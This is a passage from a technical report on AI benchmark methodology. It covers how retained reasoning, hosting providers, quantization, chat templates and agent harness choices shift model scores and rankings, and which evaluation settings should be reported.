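Baichuan-M2-32B went from the best score of the eight to the worst, while Qwen3-32B was unaffected. Both have 32 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference. The test was also milder than the ARC-AGI-3 harness, because Li and colleagues always kept the current turn's reasoning, including between tool calls.

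The failures didn't produce error messages. In one task, Baichuan made a single tool call and stopped. In another, R1-Distill-14B lost its reasoning partway through and then issued the same command 418 times. Even a model whose score doesn't drop may need far more calls. Qwen3-8B finished one task in 410 calls instead of 6.

Other evidence suggests that fresh reasoning can often replace old reasoning. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested two small Qwen models on a task that required moving files without touching locked ones, while the locks kept changing. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempted moves and deletions when it couldn't reason. When it reasoned before each action, the rate was about 2% whether or not it could see its earlier reasoning. Seeing earlier reasoning did help in episodes twice as long, where it cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. The models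 in this study could always see the full record of events, so they had the information they needed to work out the answer again. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness, by contrast, eventually dropped that record as well as the earlier reasoning.

Results also conflict for the same model. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning improved Qwen3-8B's results on multi-turn BFCL by roughly 3–5%, but Li and colleagues found no clear difference. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), which studied dialogues such as negotiation and emotional support, found that keeping earlier reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average result on three of the four tests.

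So "keep all reasoning" isn't a neutral rule, because the chat templates for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove earlier reasoning by default, and DeepSeek V4 Flash keeps it only when using tools. A better rule is to follow each developer's instructions and confirm that the harness has followed them. Where the instructions are unclear, Li and colleagues suggest a screening test of 200 tasks with the reasoning kept and 200 with it deleted. The test's margin of error is nearly 10 points either way, so it will detect a collapse like Baichuan's but could easily miss a loss of five points.

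Even a correct setup can lose the reasoning partway through. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2, the Responses interface drops reasoning if the program edits earlier parts of the conversation. A harness that shortens old tool results to save space might trigger this. The same edit would leave an open-weight model's reasoning in place if the harness stores it as ordinary text, so the same harness settings could affect the two models differently.

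### What goes wrong at outside providers

Epoch AI tested how much the choice of provider matters by running several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different services, averaging four runs for each and keeping everything else the same. Every model's scores differed between providers, some more than others. Newer models had more trouble, with the then-recent GLM-4.6 faring noticeably worse than the established Qwen3.

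The simplest fault is a request that fails because the service is busy. Epoch AI retried each request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. It did this to compare providers, and normally clears such errors before it publishes a model's score. If failures strike at random,

observed score = real score × (1 − share of requests that fail)

A model that would get 90% of questions right scores 85.5% if 5% of its requests fail and are marked wrong. Hard questions need longer responses, which are more likely to hit a time limit, so these failures may occur mostly on the questions that separate strong models.

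Some services returned empty or incomplete answers even though the model hadn't reached its output limit. Others enforced a lower limit than they advertised, or had a maximum that was too low for the benchmark. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA Diamond questions, and several services didn't allow that many. These limits may not appear in the evaluation's settings, whereas a cap set by the evaluator would.

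An effort setting can also fail to reach the provider running the model. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, Bedrock didn't receive the correct effort level, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that gpt-oss doesn't benefit from more thinking.

Proprietary services have faults too. In 2025, ARC Prize's requests consistently timed out at higher reasoning limits because its harness waited for each complete response instead of receiving it piece by piece. But the developer of a proprietary model has a strong interest in fixing faults in its service, while nobody is responsible for all the services that host a popular open-weight model.

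### A later audit of the same market

As of October 2026, services still ran the same model in different ways. In his main experiment, Parikh asked open-weight models on OpenRouter 96 questions, such as "Name a sound", to be answered in one word. Models differ in the answers they give most often, so the replies can be used to identify a model. Of 96 endpoints (each a model as offered by one provider), 92 matched the model they advertised.

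Endpoints that matched the right model didn't all run it the same way. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on nearly every request at 11 of its 15 endpoints, on none at three, and on 38% at the last one. A Kimi K2.5 endpoint that failed the fingerprint test was probably serving the right model with reasoning turned off.

Another endpoint was listed as Llama 4 Maverick but appeared to serve Google's Gemma 4. Two of its three replies gave the model's name as Gemma 4, and its token counts matched Gemma 4's exactly. The provider maintained that it was serving the official Llama model but didn't address the token counts. When Parikh let OpenRouter choose the provider on the day of the audit, OpenRouter sent four of ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick to this endpoint. Evaluators should therefore name the provider in every request and turn off automatic switching to others.

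Even with the right weights, a provider may use the wrong chat template, such as an outdated version. The template turns a list of messages into the exact text that the model receives, with markers for where each speaker begins. *AgentProv* (2026) checks for this problem by applying the official template to a message, counting the tokens and comparing the result with the count that the provider reports. The counts didn't match at 44% of 75 open-weight endpoints. Some of these had hidden system prompts. A mismatch shows that the model's input differs from what the evaluator intended, but it doesn't prove that the model performs worse.

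### How faults show in the logs

An evaluator can find most of these faults by recording error messages, input and output token counts, the reason each response ended, and the time it took, as well as the final answers.

| Fault | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|
| Failed requests that count as wrong answers | Error codes and no output tokens |
| Empty or cut-off answers | Responses that end without an answer, well below the output cap |
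| An output limit lower than advertised | Many responses that stop at the same length, below the cap in the request |
| Timeouts | Requests that end after the same number of minutes |
| Endless repetition | The same passage again and again until the cap |
| An effort setting that never reached the model | About the same number of output tokens at every effort level |
| Thinking switched off | No reasoning tokens, or very short outputs |
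| Outdated template or added prompt | More or fewer input tokens than the official template produces |
| Dropped reasoning | Input that grows by less than the model wrote, or identical tool calls |
| Heavy quantization | Often nothing |

Status codes are not always reliable. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of hosted open-weight models in late 2025, describes services that return the wrong status code or an error message with no content. A program that checks only the status code could record a failed request as a normal response with a blank answer. Reading a few dozen raw responses from each provider catches many of these problems before a full run.

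### Quantization

Quantization is hard to detect because the model still produces fluent text. Developers commonly release weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 gigabytes of memory. Quantizing the weights to 8 bits makes them less precise but halves the memory needed, and quantizing to 4 bits cuts it to a quarter, so a provider can use fewer graphics processors. *compar:IA* warns that some providers may quantize models without saying so.

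The loss depends on the method and the model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open-weight models, describes tests in which engineers from 15 organizations found the 8-bit format FP8 nearly lossless. When they used a 4-bit format in one part of the smaller model, it completely failed to calculate its next token correctly. A two-point loss would be harder to notice than that failure.

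Several methods compare a service's output, token by token, with that of a trusted copy of the model. A large difference may indicate heavy quantization, but *DiFR* (2025) warns that it may also come from a harmless difference in the tokenizer or chat template. A large difference also doesn't necessarily affect accuracy. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) measured how far hosted versions of DeepSeek models departed from a reference and found little detectable connection with their accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Either the differences were mostly harmless or GPQA Diamond is a poor test for them.

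### How CAISI ran GLM-5.2

CAISI avoided outside providers by running the open-weight models itself. Its procedure for GLM-5.2 had four main steps:

1. CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It didn't use Z.ai's service or any other company's.
2. It chose the FP8 version over the 16-bit one, because Z.ai itself appeared to serve FP8 to users.
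3. It followed the developer's recommendations for context length, output limit, temperature, top_p, system prompt and the preservation of earlier reasoning, and set thinking to maximum.
4. It ran GPQA Diamond and the mathematics benchmark AIME 2026, and reproduced the scores that Z.ai had published.

CAISI used the last step to rule out configuration errors and to confirm that quantization hadn't significantly reduced performance. It had run DeepSeek V4 Pro in much the same way a few months earlier, but reproduced only the GPQA Diamond score.

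Running the model in FP8 matches what Z.ai's customers get, while using maximum thinking is closer to testing the model at its best. These choices could conflict if 8-bit weights lowered the model's scores by a few points, but with FP8 that risk is probably small.

The proprietary models ran on cloud services. For the capability tests, CAISI had the models' system-level safeguards disabled to reduce refusals, so the tested models differed from the public versions.

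### What reproducing a score can rule out

Matching the developer's scores is good evidence against any fault that would badly damage a single long answer. A broken template, missing thinking or an output limit of a few thousand tokens would probably lower the GPQA Diamond score by far more than the noise. The check also tests the whole setup at once, so it can reveal a problem the evaluator hadn't thought to look for.

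Comparing a score with the developer's published figure can't detect small losses. CAISI reports GLM-5.2's GPQA Diamond score as 91.4%, plus or minus 2.0 points. If a configuration error lowered the model's score by three points, the result would still be compatible with Z.ai's figure. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points in a single run. A small loss matters most when the models are close, as they were on the mathematics problems.

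Both benchmarks also consist of separate questions, each answered in a single turn, so they don't test whether a server processes tool calls correctly, handles very long conversations or returns earlier reasoning to the model. Baichuan-M2-32B lost nearly all its ability on multi-turn tasks when Li and colleagues deleted its earlier reasoning, but the same deletion wouldn't affect GPQA Diamond scores because there are no earlier turns. CAISI set GLM-5.2 to preserve its reasoning, but reproducing these two scores couldn't confirm that the setting worked.

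For a stronger check, the evaluator can also run a multi-turn benchmark with the developer's own harness and compare the result with the developer's published score. If the scores match, the server can handle agent tasks, and the evaluator can switch to the harness chosen for the comparison. If the multi-turn score is lower than the published one but the GPQA Diamond score matches, the likely causes are faulty tool calls, context limits or lost reasoning, and the logs should help the evaluator tell which.

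CAISI describes no such check for the proprietary models. The check is less necessary when the developer configures the service, but evaluators still write the code that calls it. For example, the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded a proprietary model's reasoning, and a test on single questions would not have caught that either.

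## Choosing the agent harness

An evaluator testing models on single questions has little left to decide after choosing the prompt, the model settings and the provider. Agent tasks also need a harness, and two harnesses can differ in dozens of small ways. Some researchers have found that the choice of harness affects scores more than the choice of model does, while others have found that it barely affects them.

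### What a harness does in one task

Suppose an agent has to fix a calendar program that puts some meetings on the wrong day. At each step, the design of the harness can affect the result.

1. The harness writes the first prompt, with its instructions, the bug report and a description of each tool. One harness might offer a single tool that runs any command, and another might offer fifteen specialised ones.
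2. The model asks to search the project for the word "timezone". The harness has to find this request in the model's reply. If the format is slightly wrong, one harness repairs the request, while another returns an error and uses up a turn.
3. The harness runs the search, usually with a time limit.
4. The search finds 3,000 lines. The harness might pass on all of them or only the first 200, and the line with the bug might be number 1,400.
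5. The harness adds the result to the conversation. When the conversation gets too long for the model, the harness may summarise the early turns, delete them or let the run fail.
6. The model reports that it has fixed the bug. One harness stops there. Another runs the project's tests first and sends any failures back to the model for another try.

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) tested some of these design choices separately by building a harness with parts they could switch off one at a time. They ran two open-weight models in it on medical and hospital office work. On browser tasks, with a fairly tight limit on the length of each request, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded 44% of the time. Without summaries of earlier turns, its success rate fell by 39 percentage points, because the conversation outgrew the limit in 67 of 72 runs.

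Another test hid the tools behind a search function. The model could find the right tool, but had to run it through a separate command. In 95 of its 96 runs on clinical calculations, Qwen repeatedly called the tool directly by name, and the harness rejected the calls. Its score didn't change, but it used three times as many tokens.

They also compared five complete harnesses, and on two kinds of task they could measure whether a model gave an answer separately from whether the answer was right. In nine of ten comparisons, changing the harness affected how often a model gave any answer more than it affected the model's score on questions it answered in every harness. In one harness, Qwen reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs. A poor score in a harness can therefore mean that the model never finished, as can a low score under a tight token cap.

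### One standard harness or each developer's own

An evaluator can run every model in the same harness, or run each model in the product its developer built for it, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Epoch AI thinks a standard harness, such as the open-source mini-SWE-agent, is usually enough for comparing models, but recommends using leading products to find out what the best systems can do.

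A standard harness gives every model the same tools, limits and stopping rules, so no model gains an advantage because its developer has more engineers to work on a harness. If the harness is open-source, other people can read it and repeat the test years later.

The same harness can still suit one model better than another. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a harness that the software company LangChain had tuned for one model and that scored lower with another. They accept a standard harness as a valid way to compare models, but say the resulting ranking holds only for that harness.

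A standard harness can also hide differences between models by handling too much of the task itself. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found this problem in their own benchmark, which tests whether agents can collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Kimi and Claude models both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the models had almost nothing to decide. The grading program also checked the form of the records but not whether they were correct.

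When the researchers left those decisions to the models and graded the records themselves, eight models' scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open-weight models. But with a bare harness, the models now had to copy out the whole cleaned set of records, so a zero could mean that a model had made bad decisions or that it had failed at the copying.

The case for testing each model in its developer's own product is that people use these products, and a model can perform much better in them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected several examples. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. On SWE-bench Verified, xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% in an open-source harness and between 72% and 75% in xAI's own.

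But a score from a developer's own product also reflects the work that went into it. The developer may have adjusted the harness until its model did well on the benchmark, a risk that Epoch AI raises about any harness customised for one model. Products also change often, so the result may be impossible to repeat. And an open-weight model may have no product of its own, or its developer may have put little work into one.

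A buyer should therefore generally test the products, but someone comparing the underlying models needs a standard harness, or preferably several. Most of these harnesses accept other companies' models, so an evaluator can run every model in each of them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest two models in two harnesses as the smallest useful grid.

### Studies that found large effects

Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. It found no other part of the benchmark's setup that mattered as much.

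The gaps are larger on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues run. Its software benchmark has 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compare its results for SWE-Agent, a harness built for software work, with those for a general-purpose harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with SWE-Agent and 34% with the general-purpose harness. GPT-5's score at medium effort fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 points. A 34-point drop is 17 of the 50 tasks, far too many to be chance.

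Entries on public leaderboards differ in many ways at once, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each, with up to 50 steps per task. The minimal harness had no retries, no checking and no way to shorten the conversation. The improved one added retries, shorter tool descriptions and a compressed context. The full one also had the model check its work at every step, monitored for repeated actions and could return to an earlier saved state.

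| Model | Type | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Proprietary | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that a different model scored highest in each harness. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by at most 5. The harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance in scores as the model did. The ranking of two models reversed between two harnesses in six of nine comparisons, which covered three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses.

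They argue that this should be expected on long tasks. A model receives only the information the harness passes to it, so recovering from a mistake depends on both the model and the harness. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but in their view it can't make up for a harness that never reports them.

The evidence for the general claim is strong, since a 13-point rise on 100 tasks is hard to attribute to chance. The evidence for the reversals is weaker, because three of the six depend on one of two half-point leads, each a difference of one successful attempt in 200. Kimi K2.6 had one of these leads over GPT-5.4 in the improved harness, and GLM-5.1 had the other over Kimi K2.6 in the minimal harness.

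### Studies that found small effects

*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger grid of nine models in five harnesses. In each of its 150 tasks, an agent had to sort a few dozen records, such as meeting notes, into a sensible hierarchy of folders. The models' average scores spanned about 27 points out of 100, while the average effect of each harness was less than one point. GPT-6.1 Sol came first in every harness, scoring between 80.9 and 83.2. The next best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, averaged 71.5.

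The harness mattered for some models, even though its average effect was below one point. If a harness helps one model and hurts another, the two effects partly cancel out in the average. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 57.9 in one harness and 52.5 in another. It led Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash by less than a point in two harnesses and trailed it in three, once by almost four points. Changing the harness could therefore reorder two models with similar scores, though it couldn't overturn the 10-point lead at the top of the table.

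Models did not clearly score better in their own developers' harnesses here. GPT-6.1 Sol got its best score in a harness made by DeepSeek, although OpenAI's Codex was one of the five harnesses tested.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the harness moved the pass rate by 0 to 8 points but greatly changed the number of tokens used per solved task.

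| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

OpenCode's reported token use was about 40 times Goose's, but the figures for Goose look too low. An agent normally rereads its whole conversation every turn, yet Goose's figures with Qwen work out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. Goose may leave most of the reread text out of its total. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one likely cause of the gap, so the real ratio could be much smaller. If the reported ratio is right, it would matter far more to a buyer than a few points of accuracy.

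The choice of harness can greatly change how many tokens a model uses. Vats and Golev cite the Terminal-Bench 2.0 paper, in which Claude Opus 4.5 used 65 times as many input tokens with one harness as with another, and its scores differed by 5.7 points.

The harnesses also failed in different ways, and each harness's pattern was similar for both models. Goose tended to stop when it got stuck. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a plausible but wrong solution, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Two harnesses with the same pass rate can therefore require quite different amounts of checking from the user.

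### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Grid | Effect of changing the model | Effect of changing the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3 models, 3 harnesses, 100 tasks | 2.5–5 points | 8.5–13 points |
| Ou and colleagues | 9 models, 5 harnesses, 150 tasks | About 27 points between the best and worst averages | Under 1 point on average, about 5 for Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Vats and Golev | 2 models, 3 harnesses, 50 tasks | 4–10 points | 0–8 points |
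| Wang, Zhao and Ding | 5 models, 5 harnesses, 107 tasks | 58% of the variance | 12% of the variance, plus 12% that depends on the pairing |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, but built three harnesses to be different. That suits their question about choosing between leading models, but it makes a high ratio likely. If they had added a fourth model that scored 20 points below the others' average in every harness, the harness effects would be about the same, but the ratio would fall from 7.8 to about 0.2.

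Wang, Zhao and Ding's data show the same thing with real models. On questions about long patient histories, the harness mattered less than the model when they included all five models (a harness-to-model ratio of 0.64), but more when they included only their three main models (a ratio of 1.45). The harnesses and tasks were the same both times.

Task length matters too, because a harness has more chances to help or do harm over 50 steps than over five. Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks for this reason. In *MedicalHarness*, the harness and its pairing with the model accounted for 40% of the variance on the patient histories, which were too long for the model to read at once. Sorting a few dozen short records probably puts much less strain on a harness's memory.

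Task length can't be the whole explanation, because Vats and Golev found small differences in pass rate between harnesses on fairly long tasks. They gave nearly identical instructions to three mature products, none as bare as the minimal harness in the study by Zhang, Xu and colleagues. Replacing a poor harness with a decent one may matter much more than switching between two good ones.

Small samples can also make an effect look absent. The largest difference that Vats and Golev found, 8 points, has a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18, so their results are compatible with both no effect on the pass rate and an effect as large as the one Zhang, Xu and colleagues found.

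Noise can create false effects as well. In *MedicalHarness*, 18% of the variance came from differences between repeated runs of the same model in the same harness, rising to 40% on one group of tasks. Ou and colleagues ran each combination once per task, so they can't tell whether a small change in the order of two models would happen again.

The studies are therefore less contradictory than they look. Switching between reasonable harnesses is unlikely to overturn a large lead, but it could easily change which model wins when two are within about five points of each other on a long task. Many comparisons between leading proprietary and open-weight models are that close.

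### A ranking reversal on ARC-AGI-3

The puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 has two official harnesses, which ARC Prize explains in its article on GPT-6 Astra. The Standard harness is for comparing models through "the same minimal, provider-neutral interface". ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should manage with only its own visible notes. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed for it.

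In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with the Provider Adapter, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). That month, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported Standard harness scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra (quoting ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*) and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 (in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

ARC Prize's *Results* table gives one score per model and lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table doesn't label which harness was used, but a score so far above 79% presumably came from the Provider Adapter.

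| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% (presumed) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Leader | Claude, by 8.7 points | GPT, by 2.3 points |

Which model wins depends on the harness, even though both models get the same treatment in each column. GPT-6.2 Astra gains about 30 points from the adapter, and Claude gains about 19. The adapter's result is weak evidence that GPT-6.2 is the better player, because both models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can hardly separate them. But it does show that Claude's lead in the Standard harness doesn't carry over to the adapter.

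Comparing one model's score with the adapter to the other's score without it would be much more misleading. GPT-6.2 leads Claude by 21 points when only GPT-6.2 has the adapter, and Claude leads by 27 when only Claude has it.

Readers can easily make this kind of mistake. ARC Prize's table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, which looks like a jump of 92 points in two months. But the older model's score comes from the Standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so the like-for-like improvement was about 55 points, which is still very large. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI announced an era of artificial general intelligence based on the higher score.

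People also disagree about whether the Standard harness is neutral. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended it by saying that a single approach without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. It also reports that the dispute was mainly about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked some features.

The adapter scored higher and was also about 3.7 times as fast across all the GPT-6 Astra runs, according to ARC Prize. It used 49% fewer tokens on games that the model solved in both harnesses. Someone choosing a product based on the Standard harness would misjudge both cost and speed.

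ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and doesn't consider them comparable with its tests on people, who had no such tools.

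### Why only some harness effects change a ranking

On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each lost 34 points when switched to the general-purpose harness, so Claude's lead stayed at 22 points.

Switching harnesses changes a ranking only if the new harness helps one model more than another. In the grid from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, moving from the minimal to the full harness raised GPT-5.4's score by 8.5 points and GLM-5.1's by 13. GLM-5.1's extra 4.5 points turned GPT-5.4's lead of 2.5 points into a deficit of 2. Statisticians call this difference in gains the interaction between model and harness.

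The variance in that grid splits the same way. About 88% is the average effect of the harness, which raises all three models' scores together. About 3% is the average difference between models, and the remaining 9% is interaction, mixed with noise. The ratio of 7.8 therefore comes mostly from an effect that can't change the models' ranking. The rankings reversed because the interaction, though small, was three times as large as the average difference between models.

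Hardy and colleagues turn this into a formula for how far a benchmark's ranking of models can be trusted. It extends the ratio of signal to signal plus noise described earlier:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h))

Here M is the variance between models, which is the signal. T is the interaction between models and tasks, and H is the interaction between models and harnesses. R is what remains, including chance. The benchmark has t tasks and uses h harnesses. The average effect of the harness doesn't appear, because it cancels out when every model runs in the same harnesses.

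Adding tasks makes T/t and R/(t × h) smaller, but does nothing to H/h. With an unlimited number of tasks, the formula becomes

highest possible reliability = M / (M + H/h)

Suppose the variance between models is 1 and the interaction with harnesses is 0.5.

| Harnesses | Calculation | Highest possible reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / (1 + 0.5) | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 / (1 + 0.25) | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 / (1 + 0.125) | 0.89 |

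With one harness, reliability can't exceed 0.67, even with a million tasks. The benchmark would measure very precisely how the models rank in that harness, but the ranking might not hold in another. Reliability here is the square of the correlation between the measured scores and the models' real standing across harnesses, so a reliability of 0.67 means a correlation of about 0.82, and 0.89 means about 0.94.

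An evaluator with a limited budget can use the full formula to decide how to divide runs between tasks and harnesses. Suppose T is 2, R is 3.3, and the budget covers 200 runs of each model. Running 200 tasks in one harness gives a reliability of 0.66. Running 50 tasks in each of four harnesses costs about the same and gives 0.85.

Hardy and colleagues applied the method to real leaderboards and found that, with the same harnesses, even unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by less than 0.10. They also estimated how closely two harnesses would agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, depending on the benchmark. One harness's ranking is therefore a fairly good predictor of another's on some benchmarks and a very poor one on others. An evaluator can't tell which applies to a new benchmark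 without trying at least two harnesses.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) shows that fewer tasks can be enough to rank agents, but not that models would keep their order if they moved to a different harness. The study used results from 33 harnesses to test whether part of a benchmark could stand in for the whole. For agents in an unfamiliar harness, the smaller set of tasks predicted scores poorly but still put 90% of pairs in the right order. The paper therefore reports that rankings stay stable when the harness changes. But each "agent" in the study is a model together with its harness, and its place on all the tasks is predicted from its own results on some of them.

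Testing one agent on the benchmarks that Ndzomga took from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard costs about $800, so testing a model with four harnesses would cost about $3,200. Ndzomga cut the number of tasks by 44–70% by keeping only those that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved, and the remaining tasks still ranked agents well. An evaluator could use the savings to test each model with more harnesses.

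The formula assumes that the harnesses tested are a fair sample of those the claim covers. Four slightly different versions of mini-SWE-agent would count as four harnesses in the calculation but provide little more information than one. A buyer who has already chosen a harness doesn't need the formula and can pick the model that does best in that harness.

### Whether open-weight models lose more in a generic harness

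A standard harness will make the gap between open-weight and proprietary models look too wide if it holds back open-weight models more. There is reason to suspect that it does, because Epoch AI finds that harnesses matter most for weaker models, and open-weight models often trail the best proprietary ones. The largest difference it found between harnesses was 15%, for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking, while the largest for GPT-5 was 11%. But these figures cover only two models, and they depend on which harnesses people happened to try.

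How much a model's score depends on the harness may have more to do with the model's ability than with whether its weights are open. In *InfoOrgBench*, the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and cheaper proprietary model, varied by more than five points between harnesses, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's varied by about two.

The grid from Zhang, Xu and colleagues is the most direct evidence, because it has both kinds of model in the same three harnesses. To measure any extra loss, one can compare how much each kind gains from a better harness:

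extra loss for open-weight models = their average gain − the proprietary models' average gain

Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and Kimi K2.6's by 8.5, an average of 10.75. GPT-5.4 gained 8.5. The open-weight models therefore gained about two points more on average, a difference much too small to detect with 100 tasks, and the comparison includes only one proprietary model. The full harness also wasn't any developer's own product, so the grid can't show how much a model loses when it is run outside its developer's harness.

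The choice of harness can also substantially lower a proprietary model's score. The 34-point drops on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard were for Claude and GPT-5, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. A proprietary model may depend on memory features that only its provider's interface offers. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can read the reasoning as ordinary text and write a harness that keeps it.

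That makes it hard to interpret the open-weight scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's table lists the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%, next to proprietary models at 97% and above. If the DeepSeek model ran in the Standard harness and the others used the adapter, the harness explains part of that gap. It is very unlikely to explain all of it, since GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored over 70% in the Standard harness.

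Open-weight models don't always do best in the harness that seems most natural for them either. In *MedicalHarness*, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b completed none of the browser tasks in OpenAI's own Codex and 26% of them in Anthropic's Claude Code. It probably stopped early in Codex, where it used an average of 100,000 tokens per task, compared with about 4 million in Claude Code. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 scored about 10% in both, so the choice of harness changed which of the two models ranked higher. All five models in the study were open-weight, so it can't show whether proprietary models would have varied less.

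Nobody has yet published the test that would settle the question. It would run several proprietary and open-weight models, matched for ability, on the same long tasks. Each model would run in a few generic harnesses and in the one its developer recommends, with enough repeats to separate the interaction between model type and harness from noise. Until then, an evaluator who uses one generic harness has no good basis for adding points to the open-weight scores to compensate. Running both kinds in a second, quite different harness would at least show whether the gap between them stays the same.

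## Reporting the settings

An evaluator makes dozens of choices before testing a model, and none of them is visible in the final score. For example, Epoch AI measured a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% on GPQA Diamond, plus or minus 3 points, although Anthropic had announced 65%. Epoch AI believes different settings caused the gap but can't say which ones, because people who publish scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature.

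### What a reader needs to know

To check or repeat a comparison, a reader needs these details for every model in it.

| What to report | Mistake that leaving it out allows |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and test dates | Treating two versions with the same name as one model |
| Thinking setting and effort level | Mistaking a difference in thinking for a difference in ability |
| Tokens and money used per task | Assuming that two models at "high" did equal amounts of work |
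| Caps on tokens, turns and time, and how many runs hit them | Reading unfinished work as wrong answers |
| Prompt and system prompt | Crediting a model with points that came from a tailored prompt |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | Blaming a model for settings its developer advises against |
| Harness, its version, and what it does with earlier text and reasoning | Crediting the model with the harness's work |
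| Tools and internet access | Counting an answer the model looked up as one it worked out |
| Provider and numerical precision | Blaming a model for a hosting company's fault |
| Number of attempts and how they combine into a score | Comparing the best of many tries with a single try |
| Treatment of failed requests | Counting a busy server as a wrong answer |
| Safeguards, refusals and switches to another model | Reading a refusal as inability, or crediting one model with another's answer |
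| Source and date of any borrowed score | Treating results from several experiments as one experiment |
| Rule for choosing the settings, and any settings tried and dropped | Assuming that each model got an equal search |

Limits and actual use both belong on the list because models can behave very differently under the same limit. Zhang, Xu and colleagues gave three models the same 50-step limit in their harness experiment and published what each one used. Kimi K2.6 used 152 million tokens at a cost of $89, while GPT-5.4 used 39 million at a cost of $79. Readers given only the step limit would miss the fourfold difference in tokens, and from the token counts alone they would expect a much larger difference in cost.

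The number of settings tried matters because picking the best of many scores can raise the result by luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on one model, and chance varies each score with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The best of the 20 scores will be, on average, about 3.7 points above the model's real level, an advantage that a rival model tested with only one prompt doesn't get.

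Testing the chosen prompt on fresh questions removes the score advantage it gains from being selected and scored on the same questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests setting aside two to five questions for early experiments, then using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It also asks evaluators to record the settings they discarded.

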